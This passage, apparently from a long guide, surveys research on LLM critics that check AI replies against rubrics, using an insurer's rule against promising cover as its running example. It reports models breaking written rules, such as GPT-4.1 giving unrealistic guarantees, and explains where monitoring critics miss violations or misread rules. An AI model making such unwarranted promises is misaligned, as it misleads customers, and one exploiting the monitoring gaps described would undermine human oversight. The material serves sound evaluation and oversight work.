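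The Model Spec describes how a generator should behave, but it can also supply a critic's criteria. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a list of the main policies to evaluate, and OpenAI released a set of test scenarios alongside the article. The article separates hard rules from defaults and, for grey areas, adds "decision rubrics" that list considerations to balance, such as whether an action is reversible. A critic can treat hard rules as vetoes, but it has to weigh the considerations in a decision rubric. Defaults apply only until someone changes them, so the critic also needs to see the instructions that the generator received. Without them, the insurer's critic would fail a long reply even when the customer had asked for a full explanation.

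Critics may also disagree about what such a document requires. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board that guarantees a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. Three critics, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the full Model Spec of the time, a request, and an OpenAI model's response. They reasoned about possible violations, then labelled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

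| Critics | Agreement on 5,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 flagged 35.5%. At those rates, the two critics would agree by chance on whether to flag a response about 50% of the time.

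Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules, and few from oversight. In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm and got a simplified teaching example. Claude 4 Sonnet passed the response because it was educational and revealed nothing confidential. The other critic, o3, failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. The insurer would face the same difficulty with a reply such as "policies like yours normally cover burst hoses", which one critic could read as general information and another as a promise.

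The critics' disagreement matters even more when an organisation has to decide how many of them must object to a response before rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI models they tested gave a problematic response to the same request. Among requests where those models differed most, this happened for 9.7% when a majority of the critics had to flag each response, and for 49.4% when one critic was enough. A company that lets any critic veto a response could therefore reject far more responses than one that requires a majority, under the same written rules.

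All three critics are now old and the requests were deliberately difficult, so a current critic would probably do better on everyday replies. The document also caused some of the problems. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions, so even a better critic could not have found a compliant response.

### A framework for monitoring compliance

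Rules also need to be enforced once a system is running. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes govllm, an open-source framework that scores a model's replies against legal and organisational requirements during use. Each governance profile in the framework lists criteria, such as data privacy or human oversight, and gives each one a weight, a minimum score and a critic. The framework calculates a weighted total, but a model that misses the minimum on any criterion becomes ineligible for use under that profile, however high its total.

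The critic receives the profile's criteria, but the generator receives only a short message that names the type of task and the governance framework and asks for a clear and accurate response. The message is sent only if the calling software hasn't supplied its own instructions, and if the database that holds the profile is down, the conversation goes ahead without it. An insurer couldn't rely on this step to stop the generator from promising cover, because the message names the framework without stating its rules.

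A model passes through up to four zones. In the test zone, the framework scores it on artificial prompts. If it reaches the required scores, it waits in a second zone until a person approves it. It then enters production, where the framework keeps scoring its replies. If its score falls below a set level, the framework automatically moves it to quarantine, where it stays out of use until further tests show what went wrong.

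This gate can exclude a model, but it doesn't block individual replies. The critic scores a reply only after it has reached the user's screen, and the score appears beside the text. The customer with the burst hose would read the promise before seeing its poor score. A minimum score also doesn't guarantee that every reply complies. If the score were the share of replies that comply and the minimum were 0.95, a model could promise cover in one reply out of 20 and remain in production.

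Dussert tested the critics much more than the system around them. Four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, ran on a laptop and judged 49 example replies by answering four yes-or-no questions about each. Their agreement with Dussert's answers, averaged over three question orders, ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, while guessing would give about 50%. Agreement for the best model, phi4-mini, fell from 77.5% to 52.5% on data privacy when the questions came in a different order.

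Assigning each criterion to the critic that had done best on it raised overall agreement to 72.6%. But Dussert chose the critics and measured the gain on the same 49 cases, so the improvement may not hold on new cases. No other expert checked the reference answers. The models are also far weaker than current leading critics, so these results are weak evidence of how well the design would work with better critics.

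The software includes automatic quarantine and detection of falling scores, but Dussert hasn't tested either on data from real use. The plan to have a person decide when critics disagree is also untested on such data. Disagreement can be detected only in a test mode where several critics score the same reply, because in production each critic scores only its own criteria. Dussert describes the compliance score as a statistical estimate that can't replace a legal audit.

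### What the law asks of human oversight

For some uses, European Union law will require referral to a person. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The Article doesn't require a person to confirm every result, except for some biometric identification.

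A critic can support this duty by selecting replies for people to review, but it can't be the overseer, because the Article requires natural persons. Staff need to review a random sample of the replies the critic passes as well as those it rejects, because otherwise they would never see the violations it missed.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start 12 months later than planned, on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

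The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about a home policy would probably fall outside that list, so the ban on promising cover is the insurer's own rule, and the insurer has to enforce the rule itself.

### Is a rule in a prompt a constraint?

The easiest way to enforce the rule is to write "never promise cover" into the assistant's prompt. This makes promises rarer, but nothing in the software stops the assistant from making one. Training models on written rules doesn't guarantee compliance either. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In one case, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by giving unrealistic guarantees, which is close to what the insurer fears.

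Newer models follow explicit instructions much better. When Pan and colleagues put a rule for conflicts in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol never broke it in 400 judgments. Even if the judgments were independent, that result would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 0.7%. At that rate, 20,000 replies to questions about cover would include up to about 150 promises. The insurer might accept that failure rate for a rule about brevity, but is unlikely to accept it for a rule it calls absolute.

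A critic with a veto gives the insurer a second chance to catch a promise. The objection is that the critic is also a language model and can misread the reply. The software can reject every reply the critic flags, but not a promise the critic classifies as general information. On this view, the veto is only as reliable as the critic's interpretation, and the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that interpretations can differ widely. Dussert's gate has the same weakness because the code enforces the minimum score exactly, but a model supplies the score.

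Ordinary code can enforce rules that need no interpretation. It can count words or check that a reply states the correct excess. It can also deny the assistant access to the system that approves claims, so the assistant can't approve one whatever it writes. If the critic fails to answer, code can hold back the reply, whereas govllm would let the conversation continue without its governance message. OpenAI also treats the model's own behaviour as one layer among several, alongside monitoring and policy enforcement in the product.

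This answers the objection only for rules that code can test. A filter that blocks the phrase "you're covered" would also block "only a claims handler can say whether you're covered", and it would miss "don't worry about the cost of the floor". The insurer could replace the rule with one that is easier to check, such as requiring the software to add a fixed sentence to every reply saying that only a claims handler can decide a claim. But code can't guarantee that the rest of the reply doesn't contradict that sentence, so the insurer still needs a critic to look for promises, with a low rejection threshold and a claims handler for the doubtful cases.

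## Turning specialists' judgement into criteria

A claims handler at the insurer can usually tell whether a reply promises cover. The critic has to make the same judgement using only what the insurer gives it, so somebody has to write the handler's knowledge into the rubric. One of the best-documented large-scale attempts to do this comes from medicine.

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test how well AI models answer questions about health. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians contributed to it. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. A critic, originally GPT-4.1, checks each reply against one criterion at a time, and the score is a weighted sum of the results.

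Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria to apply to only one conversation each. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) put HealthBench's questions to Google and graded the AI summaries that came back. Of the 41,180 criteria it used, 30% described something to avoid, and 85% were each specific to a single conversation. The other 15% came from 34 "consensus criteria" that HealthBench reuses across conversations for recurring matters, such as whether a reply asks for missing information or refers the user to emergency care. A consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it should.

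### How HealthBench's critic compares with physicians

OpenAI checked its critic on the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict. Of all the verdicts, 77% were "met", and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

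OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1. For a single verdict, such as "met", the formula is

F1 = 2B / (2B + C + P)

where B counts the times the critic and the physician both gave that verdict, C the times only the critic did, and P the times only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Perfect agreement scores 1. A critic that marked 77% of cases as met at random would score about 0.5.

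GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's original test, and *Does the Citation Matter* got nearly the same result on a sample of 3,000 cases. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical models, tested a newer open-weight critic and also scored the physicians against each other.

| Compared with individual physicians | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original test | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1, repeated on a sample | 0.707 |
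| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 |
| Other physicians | 0.672 |

In percentage terms, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the critic.

A critic can match physicians better than they match each other without being a better judge. Suppose one physician in five takes a minority view of each case. A critic that always takes the majority view matches a randomly chosen physician 80% of the time, but two randomly chosen physicians match each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In some samples, physicians can also match each other better than critics match them. On 52 HealthBench conversations that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) examined, the physicians scored 0.728 against each other and the critics scored about 0.67.

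Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the physicians' disagreements cap the score a critic can reach, so 0.709 probably reflects those disagreements more than the critic's weakness. The disagreements do cap the score, but at a level above 0.709. If two physicians judged every case, a critic that sided with them whenever they agreed and marked every split case as not met would score about 0.86. No real critic could do this, because two physicians sometimes agree by chance, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.86 still leaves room for many errors by the critic.

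Several benchmarks have followed HealthBench. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. Each case has its own physician-written rubric, and the benchmark adjusts scores for reply length. *JHealthBench-L* is a Japanese version. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, uses the same measure of agreement but includes criteria on Chinese guidelines, regulations and access to care, because advice that is right in one health system can be wrong in another.

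Scores from different critics do not belong in one ranking. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for individual conversations but stricter on the consensus criteria, so subtracting a fixed amount from one critic's scores would not make them comparable with the other's.

### Rubrics in law and finance, and what they cost

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 legal and financial tasks with 19,356 criteria. They weighted each criterion by first choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range, such as 8 to 10 for a critically important criterion.

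Other experts then reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. But when two experts graded the same replies on 101 tasks, their kappa was only 0.589. People can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether a reply meets it, as the physicians did with HealthBench's consensus criteria. Two of the three critics that Akyürek and colleagues tested matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other, with kappas of about 0.60. The third, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.535.

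Experts agreed far more in *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. With three annotators per verdict, kappa was 0.912. The criteria probably explain much of the difference. One requires a reply to give the pH of a solution as 9.05, plus or minus 0.05. Anyone who can read the reply can check that, because the chemist did the difficult part when writing the criterion. The high kappa therefore shows that the experts wrote checkable criteria, but not that another chemist would have chosen the same ones.

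Writing such criteria takes time. An annotator spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing the question, writing 15 to 60 criteria with a justification for each, and grading three replies. The 80 tasks therefore took 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting reviewers' time. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Hourly pay was often higher than in full-time jobs in these fields. Running the finished test costs about $12 with OpenAI's o3 model. The critic in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research reports, cost about 27 cents per report.

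The insurer can't copy this approach directly. A test has a fixed list of questions, so an expert can write a rubric for each one. The insurer's assistant gets new questions every day, and writing a rubric for each would be about as much work for a claims handler as writing the reply. The insurer's criteria therefore have to be general, like HealthBench's consensus criteria, which leaves some of the expert's judgement to be made during grading. This saves most of the work of writing rubrics, but the insurer should expect agreement closer to the physicians' than to the chemists'.

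### Experts on a small team

Few organisations can recruit 182 professionals. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a three-person university team building a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The experts were professional teaching consultants. Szymanski joined the team's meetings and interviewed both the team and the consultants.

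Before the 12 weeks began, the developers interviewed several consultants and held a workshop on possible features. They then wanted recordings of real consultations as examples of good advice, but recording threatened the trust between consultants and lecturers. Four staged conversations produced too little usable material, so the developers built a simulated lecturer, and 18 paid experts typed advice to it in more than 130 conversations. One consultant managed only two or three conversations in one sitting because the problems repeated.

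The developers first drafted the criteria from online guides to good practice. They found the draft too generic, and one guessed that expert input would raise it from six out of ten to nine. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts heard how an AI critic works, edited the draft, compared the critic's ratings of chatbot replies with their own opinions, and then tried the chatbot.

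When the ratings differed, the experts clarified the wording, the scales and the context given to the critic. But they could not rerun the critic to see whether an edit had helped, and most of their changes were small. Several lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. One wanted to see the criteria in advance to have time to connect them with experience at work.

The developers next asked experts to rate full conversations and justify each rating, but this proved too tedious. The developers then did most of the rating themselves, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. They tried different prompts for the critic until its rankings came closer to the ratings from experts and developers. They therefore calibrated the critic partly to their own impression of expert judgement. Szymanski and colleagues report no measurement of that impression's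 accuracy.

If most replies scored perfectly on a criterion, the technical lead took this as a sign that it might not be important, and the team tried another. That makes sense for comparing two chatbots, since a criterion that both always meet can't help tell them apart. The same habit would be dangerous at the insurer, because an assistant that hardly ever promises cover would score almost perfectly on the insurer's most important rule, and the insurer could end up dropping it.

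The study covers one team in one institution, so it can't show how common these problems are. It suggests some low-effort improvements, such as sending the criteria out early and letting experts rerun the critic after each edit.

### When the critic supplies the expertise

An organisation short of experts might ask the critic to supply the specialist knowledge itself. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, using Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on 100 writing tasks. In the ordinary condition, the three critics scored each text with a shared rubric. In the other, each critic wrote down what a specialist would know about the task, listed biases to avoid, wrote its own rubric and then scored the text.

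One text pitched investors on a company offering paid tutoring to schoolchildren in China. With the shared rubric, the critics gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections. None noticed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. After writing down the relevant knowledge, GPT-5.1 and Claude identified the ban and gave the pitch 3.7 and 6.5, while Gemini still gave it 9.9, so the critics agreed less than they had with the shared rubric.

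Song and colleagues measured agreement as the correlation between critics' scores, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding knowledge raised the correlation by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, and lowered it by 0.06 in literature. They attribute the increases to codified standards in education and academic writing, such as citation rules, which draw critics together. Literature has no such standards, so knowing more about a genre such as gothic horror gives critics more to disagree about.

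The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each field had fewer than 20 tasks. Across all fields, the correlation fell by 0.14 for one model's texts and 0.22 for another's, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of only 0.06 in literature and large rises elsewhere. The critics also wrote separate rubrics in the knowledge condition, which alone can reduce agreement. When Song and colleagues made them use the same five headings, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.54 for one model's texts and from 0.25 to 0.70 for the other's. Because no person graded the texts, a rise in agreement doesn't show that the critics moved closer to specialists.

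Rao and Callison-Burch found a related pattern, in which AI critics disagreed more on some types of criterion than on others. Two critics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, judged reports from three AI research systems against 931 criteria that experienced AI researchers had written for 65 research questions. The critics disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% where the criterion asked for a list of items or for depth. The categories are rough because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, and the figures compare the critics only with each other. Even so, an organisation with little expert time could reasonably spend it on the criteria that call for analysis.

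### What experts can't put into words

Some knowledge may never reach the rubric, however much time the experts have. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face in a crowd and usually can't say how. Applied to rubrics, the argument runs as follows:

1. Experts judge partly by knowledge they can't put into words.
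2. A rubric contains only what someone has put into words.
3. Therefore a rubric leaves out part of what experts judge by.

Royce Sadler, who studied assessment in universities, described in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) how markers consider some work excellent overall even though it scores modestly on the listed criteria, and other work not very good even though it scores well. A particular essay can also make them think of a criterion that nobody had listed.

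The argument is valid, but "can't put into words" has a weak and a strong meaning. Sadler's last example fits the weak one, because the marker couldn't name the criterion in advance but can name it after seeing the essay. An organisation can add such criteria to its rubric as they turn up, which a later section covers. The only knowledge that stays out of the rubric permanently is the strong kind, as in Polanyi's example of the face, where even someone looking at it can't list the features that matter.

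The conclusion is also about rubrics, and a rubric is only part of a critic. For it to follow that critics judge worse than experts, the missing knowledge would have to change the verdict often, and the critic would have to have no other source for it. A critic was trained on a great deal of expert writing, so it may apply standards that the rubric omits, although its owners can't assume these are the right ones.

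In HealthBench, the physicians and the critic judged replies against the same written criteria, so their agreement doesn't show whether the criteria leave out anything that matters to physicians. A proper test would compare the rubric's scores with physicians' overall opinions of the same replies.

### Do examples and reasons fill the gap?

The usual reply to the argument is that even when experts can't state their criteria, they can grade examples and explain their verdicts, and the critic can learn from both. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later described their criteria and explained their scores for some examples. The researchers then tried several ways of making a model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, predict each expert's exact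 scores, including model editing, which directly changes a few of the model's internal values. The averages below come from the paper's results for each expert.

| What the model received | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| A description of the quality to judge | 16.1% |
| The description and examples the expert had scored | 27.1% |
| Training on the expert's scores | 33.3% |
| Editing with the expert's professional background | 29.4% |
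| Editing with background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing with background, criteria and reasons | 24.3% |

Including scored examples in the prompt improved the match for all nine experts. Adding stated criteria to the editing lowered the match for seven, as did adding both criteria and reasons. Lin and colleagues conclude that the experts' scores depended partly on tacit knowledge. They also note that the experts wrote their explanations after scoring, so some may be rationalisations.

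These results support the half of the reply about examples. They are weaker evidence against written reasons, because the reported tests of criteria and reasons used only model editing, whereas most critics read their criteria in a prompt. An editing method that handles long explanations badly would produce the same pattern. The model is also small and old. For innovativeness, its edited versions matched the experts' scores only 4% of the time, which is worse than guessing on any ordinary scale. The model was probably using a different part of the scale from the experts, which need not involve tacit knowledge.

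A chemistry exam gives cleaner evidence on whether examples help. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade students' written answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. It matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts with the criteria alone, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded answers. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers reached 86.8%. The graders' verdicts therefore followed patterns that a model could learn from examples but that the written criteria didn't capture. Those patterns may include the graders' bad habits as well as their expertise.

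Experts can also often say what a novice would get wrong, even when they can't define good work. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a test of professional judgement, uses this knowledge. Each rubric comes with the expert's reasoning, the one insight that a good answer depends on, and the wrong answer that the expert expects. In one task, a buyer offers to acquire a company and sets a 48-hour deadline. The expected mistake is to calculate whether the price is fair, when the deadline suggests that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the offer. The expected mistakes become mandatory criteria, and an answer that fails even one of these criteria scores zero. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so they would have received a respectable score without the mandatory ones.

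The insurer could easily collect the same material. A claims handler who struggles to define a promise can still mark "we'll get this sorted for you" as a failure and explain that a customer with a flooded kitchen will take it to mean that the insurer is paying. That example covers a case the rule alone leaves open. The insurer can test whether the explanation adds anything to the example by running the critic with and without the explanation on replies that the handlers have already graded.

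### Whose judgement counts when experts disagree

Qualified experts can disagree even when they use the same rubric, and then a critic can't match them all. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians graded the same replies against the same criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, and their overall scores for a reply differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

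Removing unusually harsh or lenient graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's verdicts. When they dropped the votes of the seven physicians whose verdicts were most out of line, the share of split cases fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information mattered more. A separate group of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

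| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The medical answer itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians may agree that the right response to medical uncertainty is to admit it, but when a patient's age or symptoms are missing, each may imagine a different patient. Giving graders fuller cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though perhaps not by much, because these two kinds of uncertainty explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

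Some disagreement may come from experts being inconsistent with themselves. The HealthBench data can't test this because no physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. When Lin and colleagues asked their experts to rescore proposals after about three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest changed by one point. Those percentages would fit a sample as small as eight, so they are weak evidence at most.

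Organisations have several ways of turning divided opinions into one reference label. Google Research used the majority vote of three medical experts to decide which criteria were relevant to a reply. *DRBench Pro* used a third annotator to settle disagreements between two others. Both methods produce a single label, but when two people disagree, the third effectively decides it.

*JHealthBench-L* shows how the choice can bias the reference labels. Its final labels agreed more closely with one physician (macro F1 of 0.898) than with the other (0.858), which implies that roughly 58% of the disputed verdicts were settled in the first physician's favour. A critic calibrated to those labels would learn the first physician's leanings slightly more than the second's, and nobody could tell from the final labels alone.

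Borgohain and Mariathas would rather keep every expert's verdict, so that a critic that sides with a minority of physicians can be distinguished from one that is simply wrong. Lin and colleagues similarly favour critics that report a range of expert views. But the insurer must either send a reply or hold it back, and a range of views doesn't determine which. Keeping all the verdicts is still worthwhile because they show which replies the experts find hard, and later statistical work on the critic's errors needs that information.

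Whose judgement should count depends on what the experts disagree about. If two claims handlers disagree over whether "policies like yours normally cover burst hoses" is a promise, they may be imagining different customers or policies, and showing both of them the full conversation may end the dispute. If it doesn't, the head of claims can decide, because the rule is the company's to interpret. The decision then becomes a graded example for the critic.

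Authority can't settle a question of fact in the same way. If two physicians disagree about whether advice is safe, neither a manager's preference for one of them nor an average of their opinions makes it safe. Until better evidence resolves the question, their disagreement is the best information available and a reason to send the reply to a person. The same applies to the insurer's undecided cases. If one of two handlers reads a reply as a promise, the chance that a customer will do so is far above the 5% at which the insurer stops sending replies automatically.

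## Whether a critic applies the criterion it is given

Claims handlers know what counts as a promise, but their knowledge helps only if the critic uses it. A critic can match the handlers' verdicts without using it. Suppose the assistant usually opens with a cheerful "Yes!" when it promises cover. A critic that rejected every cheerful reply would agree with the handlers most of the time, but it would pass any promise made in a sober tone.

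A critic can sometimes reach a respectable agreement rate without reading the output. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human raters. On one set of chatbot replies, the three critics gave the raters' exact score 39% to 55% of the time, while fixed scores assigned without reading the replies matched the raters' scores 60% of the time. On a set of answers to readers' questions, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was enough to match 68% of the human labels, and no critic did significantly better.

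A critic can also follow a bad rubric exactly and disagree with people, so an organisation needs to test compliance separately. A critic complies if its verdict depends on what the criterion requires and on whether the output meets it. Netflix partly tests this by comparing the critic's reasons with the raters'. A more direct test is to change the criterion or the output and check whether the verdict changes as it should.

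### Reversing the criterion

The reversal test by Bagaria and colleagues used 1,000 HealthBench conversations. A small critic changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for responses by Gemma-7B and 32.2% for responses by Llama-3.1-8B. Another small model, Mistral-7B, reversed the criteria.

In most of the failures, the critic answered "not met" to both the criterion and its reverse. It did this 824 times with Gemma's responses and 646 times with Llama's, and answered "met" to both only 8 and 31 times. Two "not met" verdicts contradict each other only if the reversed criterion is a strict negation. If "recommends going to hospital" became "recommends staying at home", the critic would be right to answer "not met" to both for a response that mentions neither. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversals by hand but could have missed pairs like this, so the test may understate how well the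 critic complied.

A second experiment kept the criterion the same and varied the response. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet it and one to violate it. The critic judged both correctly in 37.7% of pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and reversed the two verdicts in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%, 50% and 25%. Mistral-7B may have failed to write some responses as intended, but the result is still poor.

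Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the critic's verdicts from the criterion alone. Its accuracy, averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts, was about 80% to 88%. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%. They see this as a sign that a criterion's wording influences the critic regardless of the response. But the classifier could also do well because some criteria are hard to meet. If few responses give an exact dose, a careful critic will fail most of them on that criterion, and a classifier can learn the pattern.

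### Reversing the scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A critic that follows the descriptions should score an excellent summary 5 on the original scale and 1 on the reversed scale. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 makes the two scores comparable.

Critics also vary when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues ran the ordinary scale twice and calculated:

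shortfall = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run

On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 98% of the time when the scale was unchanged and 81% of the time when it was reversed, a drop of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped only four points, from 86% to 82%. The two models' rates after the reversal are similar only because GPT-5.4 was less consistent on the unchanged scale.

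A shortfall appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven critics and five test sets. GPT-5.4's shortfall was at most about four points on four of the sets and nearly 16 on the fifth, which used a ten-point scale. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the two scores. The insurer can avoid the problem by asking the critic for "met" or "not met" instead of a number.

### When critics follow the text closely

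Newer critics can follow written checks very literally. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the task was to inspect a made-up company's cloud systems and report security problems. The researchers had planted the problems, so they knew which of the 72 reports were correct. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 judged the reports under different instructions, and a report had to pass every check.

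| What the critic received | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|
| Six checks written by a person | 96% to 100% |
| Twelve checks written by a model | 0% to 4% |
| No checks, only a request for a verdict | 100% |
| A general 1-to-5 scale, with 5 needed to pass | Haiku 12.5%, Sonnet 56.2%, Opus 79.2% |

The model-written checks covered things the task had never required, such as whether the report recommended disabling anonymous access. All three critics complied well with this bad rubric, so they failed almost every correct report. With no checks, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a planted problem, and Opus passed 75% of them, because they had no instruction to look for omissions.

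The three critics differed widely only on the general scale, which left each to decide what deserved a 5. Precise checks therefore seem to reduce the influence of a critic's own habits. But all three critics came from one company, and most of the checks needed little interpretation, much less than a rule against implied promises needs.

### One rule among many

A critic may also apply a rule differently when the rule appears in a long list. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six critics on 500 conversations, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none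 when given all 57 rules together.

Depending on the critic, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when checked separately than when checked as part of the full list, and the critic was nearly always more lenient with the full list. Liao and colleagues call a critic inconsistent on a conversation when its verdict on the whole list differs from its most severe verdict on any single rule. Critics were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57.

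Some of this increase is due simply to the number of rules. A critic that wrongly flags a rule 1% of the time, independently for each rule, will flag at least one of 57 rules in about 44% of fully compliant conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). Such random errors can't explain why critics became more lenient on individual rules. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it doesn't show which verdicts were right. Some of the leniency may be correct, because rules in a long document often qualify each other.

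When the critics judged every rule and the whole list in a single answer, their overall verdict almost always followed from their verdicts on the rules. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this property "schematic adherence" and measure it by how much of the overall verdict the rubric explains. In Liao and colleagues' study, the critics' interpretation of the rules changed, rather than their adherence to their own findings.

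The insurer should use a separate call for any rule it considers absolute, as Netflix does for each criterion. Making the critic go through all the rules in one answer is a poor substitute because it reduced inconsistency for three of the critics, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Tying the verdict to evidence

An organisation can also require the critic to show what in the output supports its verdict. RULERS, a method from Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, does this in three stages:

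1. A model converts the rubric into a fixed checklist and states what kind of evidence each item needs. Software stores the list with a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text, and the critic uses the same list for every output.
2. Software numbers the sentences in the output. The critic marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and copies out supporting quotes with their sentence numbers. Software checks that each quote appears in the sentence cited. The score for a quality such as organisation depends on its total marks as a share of the maximum.
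3. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using a weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. RULERS beat four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-4o on student essays, RULERS reached a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.44 for simply asking for a score.

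The quotes account for little of that gain. In tests on the essays with GPT-4o-mini, converting simple scores to the human scale raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.54. Full RULERS reached 0.71, and removing the quotes lowered this only to 0.68. On the other three datasets, removing them lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05. These drops are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, and the models are old.

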